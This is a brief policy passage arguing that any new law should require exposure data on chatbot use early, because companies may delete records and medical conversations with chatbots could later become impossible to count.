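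Any new law should require exposure data early because governments may not be able to recover it later. A court case or a hospital file can reveal an incident years after it happened, but once companies delete their records, it may be impossible to work out how many medical conversations people had with chatbots in 2027.
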